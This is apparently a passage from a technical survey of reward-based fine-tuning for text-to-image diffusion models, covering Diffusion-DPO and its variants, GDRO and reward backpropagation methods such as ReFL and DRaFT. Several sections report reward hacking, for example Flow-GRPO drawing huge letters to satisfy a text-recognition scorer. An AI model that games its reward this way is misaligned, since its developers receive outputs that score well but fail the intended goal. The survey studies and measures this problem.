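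When training targeted the worst fifth of images, Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score rose from 0.3 to 0.9, and the average for the worst fifth rose from −1.0 to −0.4. Images for the same prompt remained as varied as the pretrained model's. The run took 0.2 GPU-days, compared with roughly three for the comparison methods. However, scores from two models not used in training barely changed, with HPSv2.1 rising from 0.26 to 0.27 and CLIP staying at 0.28. A gain mainly in the reward used for training is weaker evidence that people would like the images more. Bobrin and colleagues list the pretrained model's coverage and the bank's finite size as limitations.

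Much of the other recent work keeps the weighted denoising loss but replaces the fixed set with samples from the model being trained. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of "forward-process" methods that generate finished images with the current model, add noise to them as in pretraining, and weight the loss by how each image compares with others for the same prompt. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) breaks DiffusionNFT, one of the best known of these methods, into a weighted regression of this kind and a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. According to Zhu and colleagues, these methods converge faster than those that train on whole denoising trajectories, but the trained model can drift from the original and exploit the reward.

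Comparing images within a prompt also lets these methods push the generator away from bad images, not just towards good ones. Reward-weighted regression can only reduce a bad image's weight towards zero, because its weights are never negative.

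## Offline training from preference pairs and groups

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected images can push a generator away from bad ones, which reward-weighted regression can't do. It can use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers developed for text models and later adapted to diffusion models.

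### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the ideal tuned generator $p^*$, the exponential tilt of the reference model. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Computing $Z(c)$ is impractical, as before. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(c)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

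$$r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x^w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(x^l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l|c)}$$

Now put the trainable generator $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$, and write $\hat r_\theta(x)$ for $\beta\log\big(p_\theta(x|c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)$. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x^w)-\hat r_\theta(x^l)\big)\Big]$$

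For the two images on which annotators split 65 to 35, the loss is lowest when the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$, the two log-ratios then differ by 6.2, which gives the same 490 to 1 ratio as the KL-regularised objective.

DPO fits a reward model, although people often describe it as doing without one. $\hat r_\theta$ is called the implicit reward, and the DPO loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. Under mild assumptions, this form loses no generality, because any reward function can be written this way after adding a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal generator. The practical difference is that DPO training evaluates the implicit reward only on the stored pairs, so the reward can be badly wrong about other images without raising the loss.

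The gradient shows what an update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x^l)-\hat r_\theta(x^w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^w|c)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^l|c)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred image and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.88 when the rejected image's implicit reward is 2 higher than the preferred image's, and 0.12 when it is 2 lower. Text models trained without this weighting could degenerate.

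### Adapting DPO to diffusion models

DPO needs the probability of a finished output. For a diffusion model, that means summing over every path of half-finished images $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that could have led to $x_0$. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) avoids this sum with a series of approximations. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu et al., 2025) gives the full derivation.

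The first change is to reward whole paths instead of finished images, and to apply the KL penalty to paths as well. The KL divergence between paths is at least as large as the one between finished images, so this penalty is stricter than the intended one. The same algebra as before then gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}|c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}|c)}\right]\right)$$

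where the average runs over the paths by which the current generator could have reached each image.

Sampling those paths is the main difficulty, because a sampler runs from noise to image and nobody can choose in advance which image it will reach. Diffusion-DPO instead uses forward noising, which adds random noise to the stored image exactly as in pretraining.

The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its $T$ steps. To train on one random step at a time, Diffusion-DPO moves the average over steps outside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result is an upper bound on the loss. Finally, each denoising step is Gaussian, which turns its log-ratio into a difference of squared errors. The exact weight of each step depends on $t$, but in practice all steps get the same weight, and $\beta$ absorbs it together with $T$. With

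$$\Delta_\theta(x_t,\epsilon)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x^w_t,\epsilon^w)-\Delta_\theta(x^l_t,\epsilon^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$\Delta_\theta$ is negative when the tuned network denoises an image better than the reference model does. Typical values of $\beta$ are now in the thousands. At $\beta=2000$, if the tuned network's error is 0.0005 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.0005 higher on the rejected one, the predicted preference is 88%. An update needs only one call to each network per image, with no rollout, and the gradient passes through a single denoising step.

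Forward noising has attracted the most criticism. It would do no harm if the model were perfectly trained and the sampler were random, because denoising paths would then be noising paths in reverse. In practice, the stored images often come from another generator, and the tuned model changes as it trains. With a deterministic sampler, each image also comes from one particular starting noise, so starting from the random noise that Diffusion-DPO adds would generally produce a different image.

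Kim and colleagues replace the random noise in the loss with the predictions of two other networks, one tuned on preferred images and one on rejected images. In their controlled comparisons, these predictions worked better as targets than random noise.

### What Diffusion-DPO achieves

The usual training set is Pick-a-Pic v2, an enlarged version of the dataset used to train PickScore. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the roughly 12% of pairs without a clear preference, as in the original Diffusion-DPO setup, leaving 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts.

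Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, tested two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. One was the released Diffusion-DPO model, and the other was trained only to imitate the preferred images, using the ordinary denoising loss. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each automatic scorer rated the tuned model's image above the original model's.

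| Scorer | Diffusion-DPO | Imitating the preferred images |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| HPSv2 | 69.3 | 84.2 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| Aesthetic score | 67.0 | 82.4 |
| CLIP | 56.9 | 59.3 |

Diffusion-DPO beats the original model on every scorer, but simple imitation does better still, without using the rejected images at all.

By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that any amount of imitation training made SDXL, a stronger generator, worse. HPS scored images from their own tuned SDXL higher than those from the imitation-trained model 90% of the time, the original 85% of the time and the Diffusion-DPO model 66% of the time. The likely reason imitation hurts SDXL but helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 is that Pick-a-Pic's images are worse than SDXL's but better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's. DPO learns from the difference between two images, so it can benefit even from a pair in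 which both are worse than the generator's usual output.

Kang and colleagues traced part of the shortfall on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to two details of the method. The implicit rewards are much smaller at the early, noisy denoising steps, where the picture's layout forms, so the model learns little at those steps. The frozen reference model also restricts how far the generator can change. They gave the early steps more weight and updated the reference model toward the tuned one, up to a set distance. These changes raised the average win rate over the five scorers from 69.4% for their own Diffusion-DPO run to 78.8%, slightly above the 76.8% for imitation. Without the limit on the reference model's updates, the generator could no longer make plausible images.

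### Recovering the path to each image

InPO replaces forward noising with an estimate of the half-finished image that would actually have led to the stored one. Lu and colleagues get this estimate by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image, a procedure called DDIM inversion. Given the resulting $x_t$, the noise that connects it to the stored image is

$$\tau_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

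and the loss keeps the same form, with $\tau_t$ in place of the random $\epsilon$.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, InPO took 57.6 GPU-hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. The median HPS score was 26.65 for the original model, 27.43 after Diffusion-DPO and 28.52 after InPO. Lu and colleagues started InPO from a model already trained to imitate the preferred images. Without that earlier training, InPO scored 28.24, keeping about three quarters of its advantage over Diffusion-DPO.

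The estimate of the path doesn't have to be precise. Three inversion steps gave a score of 28.51 in 36 hours, almost the same score as the default ten steps. On SDXL, the 16 people in a user study also preferred InPO to Diffusion-DPO, although Diffusion-DPO scored slightly higher on CLIP, which measures only how well an image matches the prompt.

Inversion is unnecessary if the developer saves the starting noise when generating the images. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PNAPO, a method for rectified-flow models, the straight-line flow models described earlier. PNAPO stores the starting noise $x_T$ of both images in each pair and places the half-finished image $x_t$ on the straight line between $x_0$ and $x_T$.

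The loss again has the Diffusion-DPO form, with the error in the predicted direction $x_T-x_0$ replacing the error in the predicted noise. Some mismatch remains, because real sampling paths are only nearly straight. The stored noise also produced its image under the generator's original weights, and the same noise will lead to a different image once training changes them.

The experiments used 20,000 prompts with two images each. Tuning the flow model FLUX.1-dev with PNAPO took 35.2 GPU-hours, compared with 422.4 with Diffusion-DPO. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, the original model scored 0.65, Diffusion-DPO 0.66 and PNAPO 0.69. In a user study, ten people judged 20 pairs each and chose PNAPO's images 56% of the time overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for match to the prompt. That is too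 few judgements to distinguish the 52% from an even split.

The stored noise accounts for only part of this gain. PNAPO also adjusts $\beta$ for each pair and during training. The median HPSv2.1 score on FLUX was 30.84 for Diffusion-DPO, 31.08 with stored noise alone, 30.96 with the adjusted $\beta$ alone, and 31.71 with both.

PNAPO also can't use Pick-a-Pic's human choices, because the noise used to generate those images wasn't saved. The pairs have to come from the generator itself, and HPSv2.1 picked the winners. Diffusion-DPO had removed the separate reward model from training, but PNAPO uses one again to label the pairs.

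### Groups of scored images

Reducing a reward model's image scores to a winner and a loser discards information. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the scores and train on groups of images. They generated 16 images per prompt in advance with FLUX.1-dev and scored them either on rendering text correctly, using a text-recognition model, or on GenEval.

GDRO gives each image an implicit reward of the Diffusion-DPO kind, where $v=\epsilon-x_0$ is the direction that a flow model predicts:

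$$s_\theta(x,t)=-\beta\big(\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|v-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big)$$

With the $k$ images of a group sorted from the highest score $r_1$ to the lowest $r_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDRO}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\,\sum_{j\ge i}q_i(j)\,\log P_i(j),\qquad q_i(j)=\frac{e^{r_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m\ge i}e^{r_m/\tau}},\qquad P_i(j)=\frac{e^{s_\theta(x_j,t)}}{\sum_{m\ge i}e^{s_\theta(x_m,t)}}$$

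Here $q_i$ turns the reward model's scores for the images from rank $i$ down into target shares that add up to one, and $P_i$ does the same with their implicit rewards. Each term of the outer sum concerns which of the remaining images is best, with the first term covering the whole group, the second leaving out the top image, and so on. If three images score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the targets in the first term at $\tau=0.05$ are 88%, 12% and almost zero. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of any two images differ by their score difference divided by $\tau$, so training in effect copies the reward model's scores into the generator's implicit reward. Two images with equal scores get equal targets, whereas DPO would need a winner. With groups of two and $\tau$ close to zero, GDRO reduces to DPO.

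Wang and colleagues compared GDRO with DPO and with Flow-GRPO, an online policy-gradient method.

| Method | Text score | Corrected | GPU-hours | GenEval score | Corrected | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 0.449 | – | 0.618 | 0.465 | – |
| DPO, close to collapse | 0.816 | 0.534 | – | 0.649 | 0.416 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.871 | 0.548 | 59.7 | 0.852 | 0.476 | 250.3 |
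| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.954 | 0.481 | 149.1 | 0.893 | 0.464 | 340.0 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 29.6 | 0.852 | 0.515 | 68.4 |

GDRO reached the same scores as Flow-GRPO in half the training time on text and a little over a quarter on GenEval, because it performs no rollouts during training. However, its fixed set of images must be prepared beforehand, and it held about 314,000 images for text and 800,000 for GenEval. Flow-GRPO, at 576 images per update, generated only about 92,000 and 392,000 to reach the matching scores. The time saving is therefore most certain when several training runs share one set. Several runs may well be needed, since GDRO required a different $\beta$ for each task and a poor choice led to collapse or reward hacking.

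The corrected score is an attempt to account for reward hacking. On the text task, Flow-GRPO learned to write in huge letters, which are easy for the text-recognition model to read, at the expense of the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore had UnifiedReward, a general reward model, rate every image from 1 to 5 for match to the prompt, coherence and style. With $\hat u$ as the average rating and $r$ as the task score, the corrected score is

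$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

For GenEval they left out the match to the prompt, because that rating rose along with the hacking.

The formula is rough. Subtracting 3 magnifies small changes in $\hat u$, and the choice of constant affects the ranking. If the task score were multiplied by $\hat u$ alone, the longer Flow-GRPO run would beat GDRO on text. The formula also gives 0.565 from GDRO's ratings on that task, slightly below the reported 0.570. But at equal task scores, GDRO leads with or without the subtraction.

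People also preferred GDRO's images to Flow-GRPO's. Wang and colleagues showed 21 participants 20 sets of images from the text task. The participants judged the tuned models equal on text accuracy 83% of the time, although the models' task scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. For overall quality, they chose GDRO 34% of the time, the original model 33%, and the two Flow-GRPO versions 18% and 8%. However, GDRO's corrected score starts to fall if training continues long enough, so GDRO reduces reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

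### When preferred images become less likely

While training GDRO, Wang and colleagues noticed that the likelihood of each group's worst image fell, as intended, but the likelihood of the best image also fell, more slowly. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *ACPO* (2026) tracked it under DPO in vision-language models, where the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose briefly and then declined. The preferred answers ended at about +2 and the rejected answers at −25, so nearly all of the gap of 27 came from making the rejected answers less likely.

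The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in error on the two images. Suppose $\beta=2000$ and the network's error rises by 0.001 on the preferred image and by 0.003 on the rejected one. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, although the network has become worse at denoising both. Raising the rejected image's error is also the easier way to widen the gap, since a squared error has no upper limit but can't fall below zero.

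The preferred image's likelihood should sometimes fall. The ideal generator multiplies an image's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(c)$, which is above 1 only if the image is better than a certain average of the reference model's output. If both images in a pair are worse than that average, both should become less likely. Telling this case apart from a harmful fall requires $Z(c)$, which cancels in DPO.

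Similar pairs seem to make the problem worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies of text models that found this. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on an isolated pair behaved as expected, but on larger datasets, updates for one answer also affected answers with related meanings. Two images that one generator makes for the same prompt are usually similar, so the same could easily happen with image models.

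The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary denoising loss on the best image, which holds its likelihood up directly. GDRO does this, and some text methods add the equivalent term to DPO. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) changes the update instead, so that to first order the preferred image's loss can't rise. The idea is easy to see from the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ of the two images' denoising losses. If an update with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,(g_w-\lambda g_l)$, the preferred image's loss changes by about

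$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

This stays at or below zero as long as $\lambda\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\le\|g_w\|^2$. The more closely the two gradients align, the less the update can push away from the rejected image.

Other remedies replace the KL penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a penalty must meet to avoid displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is sufficient. In tests, a loss that meets the condition reduced displacement.

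Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model, either. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared methods on text models, and Cal-DPO, which is meant to prevent displacement, scored about half as high as plain DPO on both measures of alignment.

### Old pairs and noisy labels

Preference datasets become outdated as generators improve. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Dreamlike and a beta version of SDXL, so a developer who uses them to tune a newer model is training it on images it would rarely produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first training the reference model to imitate the preferred outputs, which brings it closer to the data. In the InPO experiments, Lu and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not for SDXL, where it would have made the model worse.

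For a strong generator, it is better to make new pairs with the generator itself, as PNAPO does. *RealDPO* (2025) instead uses real data as the preferred samples, so their quality doesn't depend on any generator.

Label noise is harder to avoid. A pair usually records one person's choice, and annotators comparing images of similar quality agree only about 65% of the time. If 100 people had judged each pair, the loss would be lowest at a moderate gap between the two images' scores. With a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty even when another annotator would have chosen the other image.

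One response is to give the gap a finite target. The loss in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 6.9 for $\alpha=0.001$. Li and colleagues designed it for another purpose, to reverse the direction in which Diffusion-DPO measures distance from the ideal generator. They show that Diffusion-DPO and reward-weighted regression use the same direction, which favours covering every good image over concentrating on the best ones.

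PNAPO reduces the influence of pairs with close reward scores by multiplying $\beta$ by $2\sigma(\delta)-1$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The factor is 0.10 for a difference of 0.2 and 0.91 for a difference of 3, so at the start of training the first pair has about a ninth of the effect of the second. Many developers discard close pairs, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues that a model can learn from them with suitable training.

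Lu and colleagues also replaced the human labels for InPO by relabelling Pick-a-Pic with PickScore and HPS, and the tuned model's median scores on both rose further. This is weak evidence of better images, because they used the same two models to label the pairs and score the results. A reward model's labels are more consistent than people's, but its mistakes are consistent too, so they don't cancel out over 850,000 pairs, as random disagreements between annotators partly do.

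## Back-propagating the reward through the generator

Reward weighting, filtering and DPO use only the score, rank or label that a judge gives an image. A person or a counting program can't provide anything more, but ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are differentiable networks, so their gradients are also available. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) argues that using reinforcement learning with such a reward "discards useful information".

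If a generator draws a dog with five legs, a low score shows that something is wrong, but not what. A method that uses only scores has to compare many pictures to learn that the extra leg is the problem, and until then each update favours or disfavours everything in a picture, including the parts that were fine. If the reward model responds to the extra leg, a single picture is enough to locate the problem, because the reward's gradient is largest at the leg's pixels.

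In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) argue for reward gradients over online policy gradients, whose updates vary widely from one batch of samples to the next. In *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to DPO, which, like policy gradients, passes back a single number for a whole video. They expect the advantage of reward gradients to grow with the size of the output. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and the reward gradient has a separate value for each. To check this, they trained video models at increasing resolutions with reward gradients and with DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues. After 100 updates, the gap in reward was wider at higher resolutions.

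Requiring a differentiable reward rules out fewer rewards than it seems to. Black and colleagues had used JPEG file size as an example of a reward without a gradient. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression and decompression as differentiable operations and rewarded images that changed little after both steps. The tuned model learned to draw simple subjects on plain backgrounds. They also used an object detector as the reward, and the tuned model stopped putting people in its pictures of a farmers' market.

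The generator also learns the reward model's mistakes through the gradient. In another experiment by Clark and colleagues, the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, but the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The tuned generator kept the animals' shapes and gave them cat-like fur, because the classifier relies heavily on texture.

### The chain rule through a rollout

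Take a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so that each denoising step computes $x_{t-1}$ from $x_t$, the prompt and the weights $\theta$. Back-propagation starts at the finished image with the reward gradient,

$$g_0=\nabla_{x_0}\,r_\phi(c,x_0)$$

and works back towards the noise, one step at a time:

$$g_t=\left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ shows how the reward would change if the half-finished image $x_t$ changed slightly. Every step uses the same weights, so the gradient for the weights is a sum over all $T$ steps:

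$$\nabla_\theta\,r_\phi(c,x_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

In each term, $\partial x_{t-1}/\partial\theta$ covers only the direct effect of the weights at that step, with $x_t$ held fixed. Their effect on earlier steps appears in the other terms.

If the generator works on latents, $g_0$ must first pass from the pixels back through the frozen decoder. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists this dependence on a compressed latent space among the drawbacks of the approach. Back-propagation can treat random noise in the sampler as a constant, because the noise doesn't depend on the weights. Clark and colleagues got similar results from samplers with and without this noise.

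With 50 steps, computing the full sum requires 50 backward passes through the denoising network. The gradient for the first step is also a product of about 50 matrices, which can make it very large or very small. The main methods differ mostly in how many terms of the sum they keep.

### ReFL

Xu and colleagues kept a single term. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a sampler of 40 denoising steps, and one round of ReFL training goes as follows:

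1. Take captioned images from the pretraining data, compute the ordinary denoising loss, and update the weights.
2. Take a prompt written by a real user and draw the starting noise.
3. Pick a random stopping point between steps 30 and 40.
4. Run the sampler to that point without storing anything for back-propagation.
5. Call the network once more, this time with gradients, and use its noise guess to compute the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$.
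6. Decode the estimate, score it with ImageReward, convert the score into a loss that falls as the reward rises, multiply by 0.001, and update the weights again.

The half-finished image $x_t$ counts as a constant, so the weights can affect the reward only through one noise guess. Putting the formula for the one-step estimate into the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,r_\phi(c,\hat x_0)=-\,s_t\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat x_0}\,r_\phi(c,\hat x_0)$$

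The factor $s_t$ also multiplies errors in the estimate. It is larger when more noise remains, so the same change in the predicted noise moves the estimated image further. For flow models, the estimate is $\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ and the factor is $t$. *CRAFT* (2026) uses this form of ReFL.

ReFL uses only late steps because ImageReward cannot reliably tell good rollouts from bad ones earlier. Xu and colleagues took several rollouts and scored the one-step estimate of the final image at every step. Up to step 15, all the estimates scored low, including those from rollouts that would end well. Between steps 15 and 30 the better rollouts began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores separated good results from bad ones. Early estimates are blurry, and the annotators had ranked only finished images, so ImageReward's training data did not show which blurry estimates would lead to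 good images. The published curves cover a single prompt, so the boundaries at steps 15 and 30 are rough, and they could differ for another sampler or reward model.

Step 40 gives the most accurate estimate, but Xu and colleagues report that using it every time made training very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues, however, trained on the last step alone and did slightly better than with ReFL. The two set-ups differed in several ways. For instance, Clark and colleagues trained a LoRA and limited the size of each gradient. Neither paper isolates the reason for the disagreement.

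Each ReFL batch contains 64 prompts for the reward and 64 captioned images for the pretraining loss, which limits drift. ReFL therefore depends partly on a fixed dataset.

### DRaFT and its variants

Clark and colleagues score the finished image instead of an estimate of it, so the reward model always receives the kind of image it was trained to score. Their basic method, DRaFT, completes a 50-step rollout and keeps every term of the gradient sum.

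Two standard techniques, LoRA and gradient checkpointing, make this fit into memory. LoRA changes a layer that computed $W_0x$ to compute $W_0x+BAx$, and trains only the small matrices $B$ and $A$. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input to each denoising step and recalculates the network's internal values during the backward pass.

DRaFT-$K$ keeps only the terms for the last $K$ steps:

$$\nabla_\theta^{(K)}=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

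The sampler still runs all 50 steps, so truncation saves only backward passes. Clark and colleagues expected truncation to save time and were surprised that it also improved the result of each update. They found that small values of $K$ worked best, although Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

At $K=1$, each expensive rollout yields only one gradient, and that gradient depends on the particular noise left in the picture before the last step. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets more out of the same rollout. It treats the finished image $x_0$ as a constant and adds a little new noise, enough to return it to the noise level of the last step:

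$$x_1'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_1}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_1}\;\epsilon'$$

The network then denoises this copy in one call, the reward model scores the result, and the method adds the copy's gradient to the total. With two copies, a rollout yields three gradients instead of one.

Using two copies made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, DRaFT-1 uses the equivalent of 52 network calls per image. Each copy adds one forward and one backward pass, equivalent to three calls, so two copies add six calls to the 52, or about 12%.

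With a large reward model, the extra scoring would take more compute. Clark and colleagues therefore tried computing the reward's pixel gradient once, on the original image, and reusing it for all the copies. Training became unstable and the model didn't learn. They suspect that the reward gradient changes too much between the original and the copies, even though the pictures are nearly identical. If so, the gradient from a single image is fairly erratic, which would also help explain why averaging over copies works so well.

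LoRA also lets users adjust the model after training. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the original and the tuned one. Clark and colleagues trained one LoRA on PickScore and another on HPSv2, added them in different proportions, and got images that blended the two styles without further training.

### One algorithm for ReFL and DRaFT

Clark and colleagues show that ReFL and all the versions of DRaFT use the same loop and differ only in where they place a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged but makes back-propagation treat it as a constant.

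The loop draws a prompt and starting noise and then denoises from step $T$ down to step 1. When it reaches a chosen step $t^*$, it applies the stop-gradient to $x_{t^*}$, so nothing that happened earlier in the rollout can contribute to the gradient. At the end it scores an image, back-propagates, and changes the weights in the direction that raises the reward. (The pseudocode in the paper subtracts the reward gradient, which would lower the reward, but the text describes gradient ascent.)

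| Method | Where the stop-gradient goes | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | A random step near the end, where the rollout also stops | The one-step estimate from that step |
| DRaFT | Step $T$, where it has no effect because $x_T$ is pure noise | The finished image |
| DRaFT-$K$ | Step $K$ | The finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | Step 1 | The finished image and its denoised copies |

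If ReFL always stops at step 1, it becomes DRaFT-1. The sampler's usual move is to compute the one-step estimate and then mix some of the predicted noise back in:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

At the last step $\bar\alpha_0=1$, so the second term vanishes and the estimate is the finished image.

In this comparison, the methods look more alike than their names suggest. ReFL and DRaFT-1 both send the gradient through one network call. ReFL varies the noise level of that call and so scores a less accurate picture, while DRaFT-1 always scores a finished picture but trains at only one noise level. The pretraining loss is separate from the loop, so a developer could add it to any of these methods or leave it out of ReFL.

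### AlignProp

AlignProp (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues) also fits this loop. Like DRaFT, it completes the rollout and scores the finished image, but it draws the truncation depth $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

The reasoning behind AlignProp comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. DDPO treats each denoising step as a separate action. In AlignProp, the situation is the prompt and the starting noise, the action is the finished image, and the policy is the whole denoising rollout. The reward therefore applies to a single action, so there is no need to work out which of 50 steps was responsible for it.

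This policy is recurrent, because the same network repeatedly processes its own output. Recurrent networks have long been trained by unrolling them and back-propagating through every step, so the known remedies for long sequences also apply here. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues first back-propagated through all 50 steps, but within two epochs the model was producing the same image for every prompt. Back-propagating through a small, fixed number of steps avoids this but biases the gradient, because it ignores how the early steps affect the final image. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues instead chose the number of steps at random, an idea they took from Tallec and Ollivier, who had shown in 2017 that varying the truncation length can reduce this bias.

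Randomizing the depth $K$ reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The last denoising step contributes to nearly every update. A step halfway through the rollout contributes only when $K$ is at least 25, which happens about half the time, and the first step contributes to a few percent of updates. On average, AlignProp therefore follows a version of the full gradient that gives less weight to earlier steps. Dividing each term by its probability of being included would correct for this, but AlignProp's formula doesn't do this, and the correction would give the most weight to the long gradients that caused the collapse.

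Like DRaFT, AlignProp trains a LoRA and uses checkpointing. In one test, the prompts asked for various objects "and books", but the reward was 1 minus an object detector's confidence that books were present. The tuned model learned to leave the books out.

### How the last step can change the whole image

DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV train the network only on the final denoising step, when little but fine detail can still change. One might therefore expect training to improve fur and sharpen edges but leave the composition the same. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues suggested that such shallow back-propagation might prevent training from changing an image's content.

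Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the LoRA on and off during a rollout. With the LoRA off, the sampler uses the original Stable Diffusion weights.

In one test, they left the LoRA off at first and switched it on for the last $M$ steps, with $M$ ranging from 2 to 50. The LoRA had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially. If training had affected only the final step, $M=2$ would have been enough to produce the tuned model's images. They also ran the reverse test, using the LoRA only for the first $M$ steps, and found that the early steps matter too. Both tests indicate that the change learned at the last step was active throughout the rollout, though the evidence is sample images, not measurements.

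This is partly because all the steps share the same weights. The network receives the time $t$ as an input, so it could learn to change its behaviour only at the last step, but nothing in the training rewards it for keeping its behaviour at the earlier steps unchanged.

The sampler's arithmetic then amplifies the change. Dividing the sampler's formula by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and adding up all the steps gives the finished image as a weighted sum of the network's noise guesses:

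$$x_0=\frac{x_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t-s_{t-1}\big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c),\qquad s_0=0$$

Suppose the LoRA shifts every noise prediction by the same small amount $\delta$. If the LoRA is active for only the last $M$ steps, the weights add up to $s_M$ and the image moves by $-s_M\,\delta$. The size of this shift is a third of $\delta$ if those steps start at $\bar\alpha=0.9$, and about ten times $\delta$, or 30 times as much, if they start at $\bar\alpha=0.01$. A real network would react to the altered image and change its later predictions, so these figures are only illustrative. They show how an adjustment too small to notice at the last step can become visible over a whole rollout.

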